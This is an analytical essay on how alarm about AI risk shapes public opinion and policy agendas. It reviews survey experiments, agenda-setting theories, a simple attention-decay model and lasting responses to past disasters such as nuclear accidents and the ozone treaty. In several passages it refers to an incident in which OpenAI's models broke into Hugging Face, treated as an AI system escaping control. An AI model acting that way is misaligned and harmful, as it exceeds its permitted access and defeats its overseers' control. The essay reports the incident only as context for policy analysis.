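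Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also adjusted their results for the number of tests. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. Bold marks changes that remained significant after the adjustment, and a dash means the article reports no result.

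| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
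| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made extinction seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third study did not reproduce this result. Its figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a very small one remains possible.

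In every group of the third study, including the one that had just read about extinction, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This matches the order of worries in YouGov's polls.

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants for ratings right after showing them one set of headlines, so they did not measure how attention shifts over months of coverage. A person can also worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

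Showing distraction at that level would take several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the charge into separate claims, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this hype draws attention away from present harms. For the first claim, it offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. No survey experiment can decide between these explanations, because researchers can't randomly assign ministries or investors to a world without the warnings.

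### Job losses, hope and doomsday

Fear of job losses also changes what people want from government. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.

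Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, well beyond what chance would explain, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But the pessimistic, optimistic and balanced statements all raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Some of the effect may therefore come from prompting people to think about AI policy at all, whatever the message. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, though the experiment took place before the partisan gap in worry about AI grew to its 2026 size.

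In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that messages about AI's environmental benefits also lowered support for regulation, and that they raised support for subsidies.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Oxford master's student Johanna, compared fear with hope more directly. The study divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article produced the largest increases in perceived risk and in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

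All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article did well because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work, which fits Witte's model. But only the articles were randomly assigned, so other differences between readers could explain how their fear and their confidence in regulation were linked to their support. Johanna also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and because there was only one article for each tone, some other feature of the articles may have affected the results.

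Readers' views seem to depend more on how frightening a text is than on whether it describes AI as a person. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave American volunteers seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI. Half of them read versions in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions", and the others read versions with that language removed. The wording made little or no difference to the readers' views, including how they divided responsibility for harm between users, developers and the AI system. This is some evidence against the worry that calling a model "rogue" leads people to blame its makers less. The evidence is indirect, because the articles explained how the technology works and did not report an accident.

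Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues tested for changes in opinion with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The evidence favoured little or no change in how people assigned responsibility to users and developers, or in whether they expected AI to replace workers. It was inconclusive on whether opinions changed about humans losing control of AI, although the packet was about dangers of that kind. These are before-and-after comparisons within one group, so they share a weakness with the Harvard survey.

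### Which warnings people say would move them

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Of the six themes tested, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last.

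People's preferences among slogans don't show what would mobilise them, although Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, say they do. People might prefer a message because it repeats what they already believe, and even the least popular message might change minds. Research on fear appeals also gives little support to Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that extinction messages are likely to fail because reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, 89 of which involved messages that mentioned death, and three predictions they derived from the same theory about fear of death all failed.

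A real incident may make a remote danger easier to believe. The consultancy Engagious tested scripts about AI risk in the weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the consultants had not expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophic risk plausible, but that adding one "made a real difference". People who put their hopes in warning shots would predict this. However, the new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so two things had changed at once. Respondents started to mention films such as *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*.

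Wording affects answers about policy as well as extinction. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question presented it. Part of that range may reflect real differences between the proposals, since the lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models.

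### Repeated alarms

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear should reduce an old one. If so, worry about inflation could make AI campaigners' work harder by reducing fear of AI. Fear of AI could also set back other causes, for example by reducing concern about the climate.

The Covid pandemic was a severe test of the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid. This was not a randomized experiment, so something else could have kept climate concern up while Covid pushed it down. Still, if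 worry had a strict limit, a pandemic that closed schools and killed tens of thousands of Britons in a few months should have displaced some concern about climate change.

Another survey, *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, found that people whom the pandemic affected more emotionally tended to see climate change as a greater risk. That could mean that one fear increases another, or that some people worry more about everything. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the overall evidence as mixed, and cites findings that worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic. One possible explanation for these differing results is that people's attention is more limited than their capacity to worry.

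Repeated warnings could also lose their force if nothing happens. Tornado warnings are a good way to test this, because forecasters issue many of them and the public soon learns whether each was right. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using casualty records that began in 1986. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms, although earlier researchers had found little sign of a cry-wolf effect. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because such areas may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. But it has the advantage of counting deaths and injuries, whereas most of the AI research counts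 answers to questions. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that there is merit in reducing false alarms, even if forecasters miss a storm or give less notice as a result.

False alarms are harder to identify for AI than for tornadoes. A tornado warning covers an hour or so, but a warning of extinction within a decade can't be proved wrong for ten years. Even a decade without a catastrophe wouldn't refute Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10%. If the true risk were 10%, there would be no catastrophe nine times out of ten, and the public might still remember the estimate as a mistake. Warnings that sound more certain or have a closer deadline, such as talk of AI killing everyone by the end of the 2020s, are more likely to damage trust if the date passes. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism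 and build trust in a warning and its source. For AI researchers, that would mean stating probabilities and dates from the start and explaining any forecast that fails.

### How much changes, for how long, and who acts

In most of these experiments, opinion moved a little, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale or about seven percentage points. A shift of seven percentage points would give a proposal with 46% support a majority. Real coverage could have a larger effect, because people hear an alarm many times and from people they trust, or a smaller one, because many people skip the story or hear somebody dismiss it.

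The effects may not last long. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in how many wanted politicians to intervene. With groups of that size, they could have missed a difference of less than about five points, so some of the original effect may have survived. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and the German government collapsed. Those events affected every group alike, so the comparison is still fair, but they may have helped people forget a short statement by an invented politician. People would be reminded more often of a real alarm that stayed in the news.

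Behaviour changed least. Almost 43% of participants in the same experiment said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI, but only about 3% of all participants did. The link came at the end of a long survey, which probably put some people off. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced statements made them about three points less willing. Perhaps readers felt no need to act when a politician had promised to protect workers.

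Research on vaccination shows a similar pattern, even though getting vaccinated is a simple act with a personal benefit. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals improved attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between people given tetanus information with a fear appeal and those given it without one.

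Even so, Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3% signing rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States. This estimate is optimistic because a campaign would first have to show everyone the petition, as the researchers did with their participants. But a campaign can succeed with a small minority of active supporters, so the average change in opinion may matter less than whether the campaign can find those people and give them something to do while they are still alarmed.

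## How alarm reaches the policy agenda and why it leaves

Legislators can hold only so many hearings and votes, so even a campaign that mobilises its supporters has to compete with other problems for their time. Political scientists have four main accounts of how a new problem gets that time and why it later loses it. All four come from studies of American government, mostly on subjects such as pollution, transport and nuclear power, so they may not fully apply to AI.

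### Why interest fades before the problem is solved

The economist Anthony Downs wrote the oldest of these accounts when concern about pollution had recently surged in the United States. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed about a problem, but the public has barely noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
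3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of drivers want to keep them.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. A newer issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though still more than it did before the cycle began.

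In this account the public loses interest because of what the remedy would require, even though the danger may be as great as ever. Downs thought the bodies governments create during the surge "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the 1960s War on Poverty, but the office was gone by 1975 and Congress abolished its successor in 1981. Some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children, outlived both.

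*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood conclude that activity falls from its peak but does not return to its old level.

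Policy areas vary a lot around that average. Defence went from 13 changes in the 1930s to about 49 per decade after its wartime peak, but housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, had about 16 both before and after. The figures for the 1930s cover less than seven years, which makes later decades look busier. An abolition also counts as activity, and officials can reorganise an agency without changing what it does. The environment, Downs's own subject, is a more persuasive case. Peters and Hogwood found no organisational changes there before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 between 1970 and mid-1982, after public concern had peaked.

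They also noticed that Downs does not make clear whether the government acts before or after people learn what a solution costs. If it acts before, an agency will already have staff and clients who will defend it when enthusiasm fades, but if it waits, the agency may never be created. Much therefore depends on how quickly a government can act, which depends on what it has ready.

### Problems, proposals and politics

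John Kingdon based his 1984 account on research into health and transport policy in Washington. He built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people exist independently and meet partly by chance. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's inventors, who wrote of "decision makers looking for work".

Kingdon describes three streams. In the problem stream, a disaster or a bad statistic persuades officials that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists spend years refining proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens, and people who have been promoting a proposal try to attach it to the current problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the framework suits situations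 in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as they can with AI.

Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists five ways a policy window closes: the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, a key person leaves, people decide that nothing will come of it, or no single proposal emerges. The last is a particular risk for AI, because people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether to pause it, license it or make companies pay for the harm it does. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warned that policymakers may start to treat a divided group of experts as just another set of lobbies. They contrast a public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 with scientists' campaign against missile defences during the Cold War. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about a treaty in 1972. Stix and Maas chose these examples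 to support their argument, so the pattern may be less regular than it looks.

The European Union's AI Act is an example of a proposal that came before the alarm. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, warned that the draft law did not cover general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared 15 months later and made the gap "politically impossible to ignore", according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. This is the institute's own account of being right, but the dates support it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, is gloomier about the same period and thinks the opportunity was too small for everything that AI policy organisations tried to do with it. They may both be right, because the EU already had a bill in progress, whereas campaigners elsewhere often had to start from nothing.

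Kingdon's framework is easier to apply after an event than before it. An analyst can always explain a law's passage by finding a policy window, or its failure by concluding that one of the streams was missing. The framework is testable only when someone says in advance which proposals are ready and what kind of event would help them.

### Four kinds of disaster

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters change the agenda and others do not. He used congressional hearings and testimony to trace what legislators and witnesses discussed. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, he related attention in Congress to five things: news coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the debate, and whether they supported or criticised existing policy.

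This model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes, because earthquakes involved more politics. Earthquake scientists and engineers pressed Congress to prevent damage, while no comparable group did so for hurricanes, even though hurricanes caused enormous damage. Witnesses at congressional hearings who discussed a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mainly about disaster relief. When no particular event was being discussed, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme of research and prevention that earthquake scientists and engineers could defend and improve between disasters.

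Oil spills and nuclear accidents affect industries that have organised critics. Oil on a beach helps those critics because it is visible and has an obvious source. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress ended a long stalemate over oil-spill legislation. Radiation is invisible, and the two sides interpreted the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 differently. Opponents of nuclear power saw proof of danger, while supporters could point out that very little radiation had escaped.

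Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reports that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Groups that wanted change often tried to widen the issue, for example from one ship to the whole oil industry, while groups that feared change tried to contain it. An event therefore matters most where a group is ready to use it, though prepared opponents can limit its effect. The evidence is thinner for industrial accidents than for natural disasters, because the United States has had few large oil spills and no other reactor accident as prominent as Three Mile Island. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether an outcome reflects the particular accident or the field it occurred in.

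### Long stability and short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put less weight on any single event. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policies that barely change for years and then change a great deal. Congress as a whole can deal with only a few problems at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of committee members, officials and lobbyists. Members of a group tend to share a view of the subject and overlook information that does not fit it. Policy falls further behind events until outsiders get involved, often through a different committee, a court or a state government. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the result as a jump from one stable state to another, with much higher or lower output.

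A made-up example shows why events of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose pressure for reform grows by two points a month as a problem gets worse, and legislators act only when it reaches 60. An accident that adds 15 points in month 10 raises the total from 20 to 35, and legislators don't act. The same accident in month 24 raises it from 48 to 63, and they do. More than three-quarters of that pressure built up without the accident, though newspapers would credit the accident for the reform.

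American nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, orders for new reactors had already collapsed, and opponents had taken their objections to courts, state regulators and new congressional committees. A burst of attention can also favour an industry. In the 1950s, hopes of cheap atomic power led Congress to support institutions that both promoted and regulated reactors. Alarm about China's progress could similarly benefit the AI industry.

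### How quickly a window closes

A simple model gives a feel for the timing. Suppose that attention to an alarm halves at regular intervals:

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here A₀ is attention at its peak, t is the number of weeks since the peak, and h is the half-life in weeks. With an illustrative half-life of six weeks, about 40% of peak attention remains after eight weeks and about 0.25% after 52.

Suppose also that legislative leaders will make time for a bill only while attention is at least a quarter of its peak. That gives the bill's supporters two half-lives, or 12 weeks. If a draft already exists and needs eight weeks of negotiation, they can get a vote in time. If they need 26 weeks to write and negotiate a new bill, attention will have fallen to 5% of its peak by the time they finish. The initial alarm would have to be about five times as large to keep attention above that same level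 for 26 weeks. Doubling the alarm adds only six weeks, so campaigners would usually gain more from writing a bill in advance than from frightening the public more.

This is why policymakers tend to choose existing drafts, even when they suit the problem badly. The midterm elections took place exactly eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. A new Congress meets in early January, when attention is at about 15% of its September level, according to the model. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

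The conclusion depends on the half-life. With a half-life of 12 weeks, 22% of the attention would remain after 26 weeks, and the slower bill would only just miss its chance. The model also leaves out revivals of attention. By the time Coxon resigned, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, attention should have fallen to 45% of its July level, but it rose far above the July level instead. If an equally large alarm arrived every six weeks, attention would approach twice the original peak just after each alarm (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2) and fall back only to about the original peak before the next. That assumes people do not tire of alarms, which research on tornado warnings gives some reason to doubt.

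In the last stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, old problems keep some of the attention they gained, which suggests adding a floor to the simple model. If the floor were 5% of the peak, attention after a year would be about 20 times what the model gives without it.

A more basic objection is that governments do much of their work without public attention. An inspector with a budget and legal powers can do the same job a year after a scandal as during it. Officials often write the detailed rules under a new law after the public has moved on. By then, most of the people still taking part are paid to do so, and their attention does not fade as the public's does. TechCentral.ie cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen of more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in one year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 170% more than three years earlier.

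### Measuring legislators' attention to AI

Attention to AI is easier to measure than influence on policy. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles from 2017 to 2019 to test whether one group's attention predicted another's.

| When attention rose among | Attention rose among | Increase over a normal week |
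|---|---|---|
| The public | Congress | 22.4% |
| The New York Times | Congress | 13.1% |
| Congress | The New York Times | 8.5% |
| Congress | The public | 2.4% |

Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an ordinary week and a busy one. All four are larger than chance would easily explain, and they suggest that members of Congress followed the public much more than they led it. But the 22.4% amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public. And some outside event may have prompted both them and Congress to tweet in the same week.

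The public's influence was clearest in tweets about AI's economic promise (20.2%). For tweets about ethics, which included safety, the estimate was 13.1% and could have been due to chance. Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing legislators' attention to AI's ethical problems. That is a fair reading, but the two estimates are not far apart, and a larger sample might have found an effect for ethics too. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while it reached only about 8% of the public's. Members of Congress probably got the subject from somewhere else, perhaps from academics and campaigners.

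Legislators can become interested without any alarm. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment with American state legislators in which expert information raised engagement with AI policy by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with a control group. Ethical and economic messages were equally effective. However, the experiment measured interest, which doesn't show that legislators would give anything up to solve a problem.

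Holding a congressional hearing takes more effort than posting a tweet. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of these hearings, shows that the House Financial Services Committee held more hearings, with more witnesses, after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The increase lasted several years, while people were still losing homes and jobs. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, which began in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The titles of the first three referred to rules, principles and legislation, and the fourth was about the future of journalism. Interest in AI had continued but spread to other subjects.

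Congress has also seen a boom in AI bills, on subjects from security to healthcare, according to research by Heonuk Ha that Grossmann discusses on a podcast (*Making AI policy*). Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the boom is weak evidence that Congress is close to passing any of them.

None of these studies compares hearings or bills with a record of AI incidents, so they cannot show whether incidents drive legislative attention. Stix and Maas credit high-profile incidents with some early AI rules, such as an Illinois law on AI in job interviews, but they give examples and do not count the incidents that led to no rules. *Framing AI Regulation in Congress* (2026), a conference paper, notes that little is known about how members of Congress frame and debate AI regulation.

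Outside the United States, the public may not be leading politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, of which academics wrote 31 and politicians 14. Sweden's parliament had been relatively quiet about AI while the EU was writing a law that would apply in Sweden. The paper also cites earlier research in which Swedish voters took their views on computers and robots from the parties, not the other way round. A country can therefore get AI rules without much national alarm, because officials elsewhere have put AI on their own agenda.

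### What the four accounts predict for AI

The accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations about an alarm like the one in September 2026.

| Account | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Interest falls as people learn what restraint would cost, but new bodies survive | Interest collapses before anyone discusses the cost |
| Kingdon | The measures that pass existed before the alarm | Congress passes a new idea that somebody thought of afterwards |
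| Birkland | Organised groups on both sides fight over what the event means | The two sides quickly agree on a remedy |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Little changes for years, then a great deal changes at once | Policy changes steadily by moderate amounts |

Downs's cycle fits AI only partly. He thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it was not exciting in itself. Few people have yet suffered from an AI system escaping control, and many like using AI or have money invested in it. But AI is exciting, and companies keep releasing new models, so the subject has more chances to return to the news than poverty or smog did.

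The September alarm also lacked the optimism of Downs's second stage. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which gave little reason to expect a quick solution. Opponents of a slowdown could also point from the start to the risk of losing to China. People may therefore get discouraged sooner than Downs would expect.

Among Birkland's four fields, nuclear power looks most like AI. Both have organised supporters and critics, and both can have serious accidents that leave no visible damage. The main difference is that a company usually tries to contain the issue after an accident, whereas OpenAI called its own break-in a warning shot for the world. Such admissions make it harder for officials to deny that there is a problem, so more of the debate shifts to how to fix it.

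AI companies are well prepared for the fight over regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported, based on documents, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken European rules while publicly calling for stronger ones. TechCentral.ie describes Anthropic promoting tighter regulation while OpenAI worked to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. A company that warns of danger can also offer legislators a remedy it finds acceptable, which makes it active in both Kingdon's problem stream and his policy stream. It can also afford to keep a draft ready for years.

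Partisanship may make the next burst of policy harder to start. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Neither party owned the issue then, and advocates could present AI as part of whichever policy field offered the least resistance, a tactic the paper calls "subsystem shopping". Cooperation between the parties became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from easy measures to stricter ones. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part in the survey, and the case studies covered only laws that passed, so the study may overstate how easy cooperation used to be. The later split between liberals and conservatives over AI is consistent with its account.

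A long quiet period after September would be consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's account, so that account will be hard to test soon. Kingdon's is easier to test. The "kill switch" proposal in Congress came only a day after OpenAI's disclosure in July, which would have been difficult if nobody had thought about one before. One proposal is weak evidence, but researchers could compare the text of every AI measure that passes in 2027 with bills and policy papers from before that disclosure. If most of the wording is new, having a draft ready matters less than Kingdon's account and the decay model suggest.

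## What lasted after disasters in other fields

It is too early to tell which of the measures that follow alarm about AI will last. Older disasters are more useful because the rules and agencies they produced have had years, sometimes decades, to lapse. A measure passes the four checks for durability if it is binding, was still in force after one year and after two, is staffed and funded, and has not been weakened since.

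### Three reactor accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An instrument wrongly showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and their actions made the accident worse. Part of the core melted. The radiation dose at the edge of the site was about 1 millisievert, roughly a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year. Even so, about 140,000 people left the area.

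Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the response to the Three Mile Island accident in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). A presidential commission concluded that the regulator, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not keep nuclear plants acceptably safe. The regulator then made operators write and rehearse emergency plans, and in 1980 it issued a long list of new safety requirements, which it applied through licences, orders and regulations. These requirements easily pass the first three checks. As for the fourth, President Trump ordered the regulator in May 2025 to revise its rules wholesale, so even a reform that has lasted 45 years can come under attack.

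The nuclear industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. It inspects plants and shares the results among its members, so managers of a badly run plant have to face their peers. The institute is a hard case for the first check because it cannot fine a company or take away its licence. But every operator knew that an accident at a competitor's plant could ruin the whole industry, and a government regulator backed the institute. Operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl.

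No treaty followed Three Mile Island. Very little radiation had escaped, and the United States could fix the faults by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, did draw up guidelines in the early 1980s on reporting accidents and helping other countries respond. The guidelines were voluntary, but they were already written when governments later needed them.

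After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident if the radiation could affect them. It came into force a month later and has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The other sets out how countries ask for and give help. It came into force in February 1987 and had 128 parties by November 2023, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

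The negotiators were quick because they could start from the guidelines and because they put off the harder question of how safe a reactor has to be. A convention on reactor safety came into force only in October 1996. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and carries no sanctions. Chernobyl also prompted reform of the treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents, but that reform took even longer. One resulting agreement came into force in 2015 and others in 2022, nearly 36 years after the explosion.

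The two conventions of 1986 have lasted, but they required little of governments. Warning a neighbour about an accident causes a government some embarrassment, while rebuilding its reactors would cost billions. The conventions are binding in international law, but nobody can punish a country that doesn't report an accident, so they pass the first check only in a weak sense.

The tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 160,000 people fled. By September, the IAEA's member states had unanimously endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, but it was not binding. Switzerland later proposed amending the convention on reactor safety to require operators to install back-up systems that would contain radioactivity in an accident. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Switzerland gave up on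 the amendment amid opposition from the United States and Russia, and that many countries feared the cost of upgrading old plants. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old.

Once it was clear that the amendment would fail, the conference's president, Rafael Grossi, proposed a declaration instead, and the parties approved it by consensus on 9 February 2015, according to the IAEA. The declaration calls for "reasonably practicable" safety improvements and is not binding. The European Union, whose members were used to legislating together, had already responded to the same accident with a stricter, binding directive in July 2014.

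The most drastic response came from Germany, which had not had an accident. In the summer of 2011 its parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear plants by the end of 2022. Eight of the 17 reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This measure passes every check apart from that short delay. But Germany had first passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. The accident revived a policy that a party and a large protest movement already supported. France, which had far more reactors and no phase-out law, kept nearly all of them running.

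### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFC production.

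The speed is misleading because much of the work had already been done. Governments had adopted a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the scientists published their discovery. The UN Environment Programme had been bringing negotiators together for years. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had begun to see a profitable market in substitutes and dropped its opposition to international limits. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, came to support a strong treaty.

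It is also hard to say how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs had caused the hole. Research flights over Antarctica were still collecting the decisive measurements that month. The hole probably made the danger feel more urgent, but negotiators relied mainly on the older theory, and some treaty might well have followed without the hole.

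The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success among these cases. Every country has ratified it, and the world has phased out about 98% of the substances it covers, compared with 1990 levels. Members can restrict trade with countries that don't join, which gives the protocol some force, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the phase-out. Governments have amended it several times, mostly to make it stricter. The first version required only a cut in CFC production, and the requirement for a full phase-out came later, so countries did not have to agree to the most expensive step at the start.

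### Sputnik, September 2001 and Covid-19

Alarm can produce lasting institutions even when nobody has been hurt. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States had created the space agency NASA and the military research agency now known as DARPA, and had passed a law to pay for more science teaching. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an older aviation research committee. Both agencies are still operating and funded nearly 70 years later, although NASA's share of federal spending has fallen from over 4% in the mid-1960s to under 0.5%. The alarm was about falling behind, and the agencies were created to speed up technology rather than restrain it.

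The attacks of 11 September 2001 also led to quick action. Seventeen days later, the UN Security Council passed a resolution that required every country to act against the financing of terrorism. Congress created a federal agency for airport security in November and passed a law setting up the Department of Homeland Security a year later.

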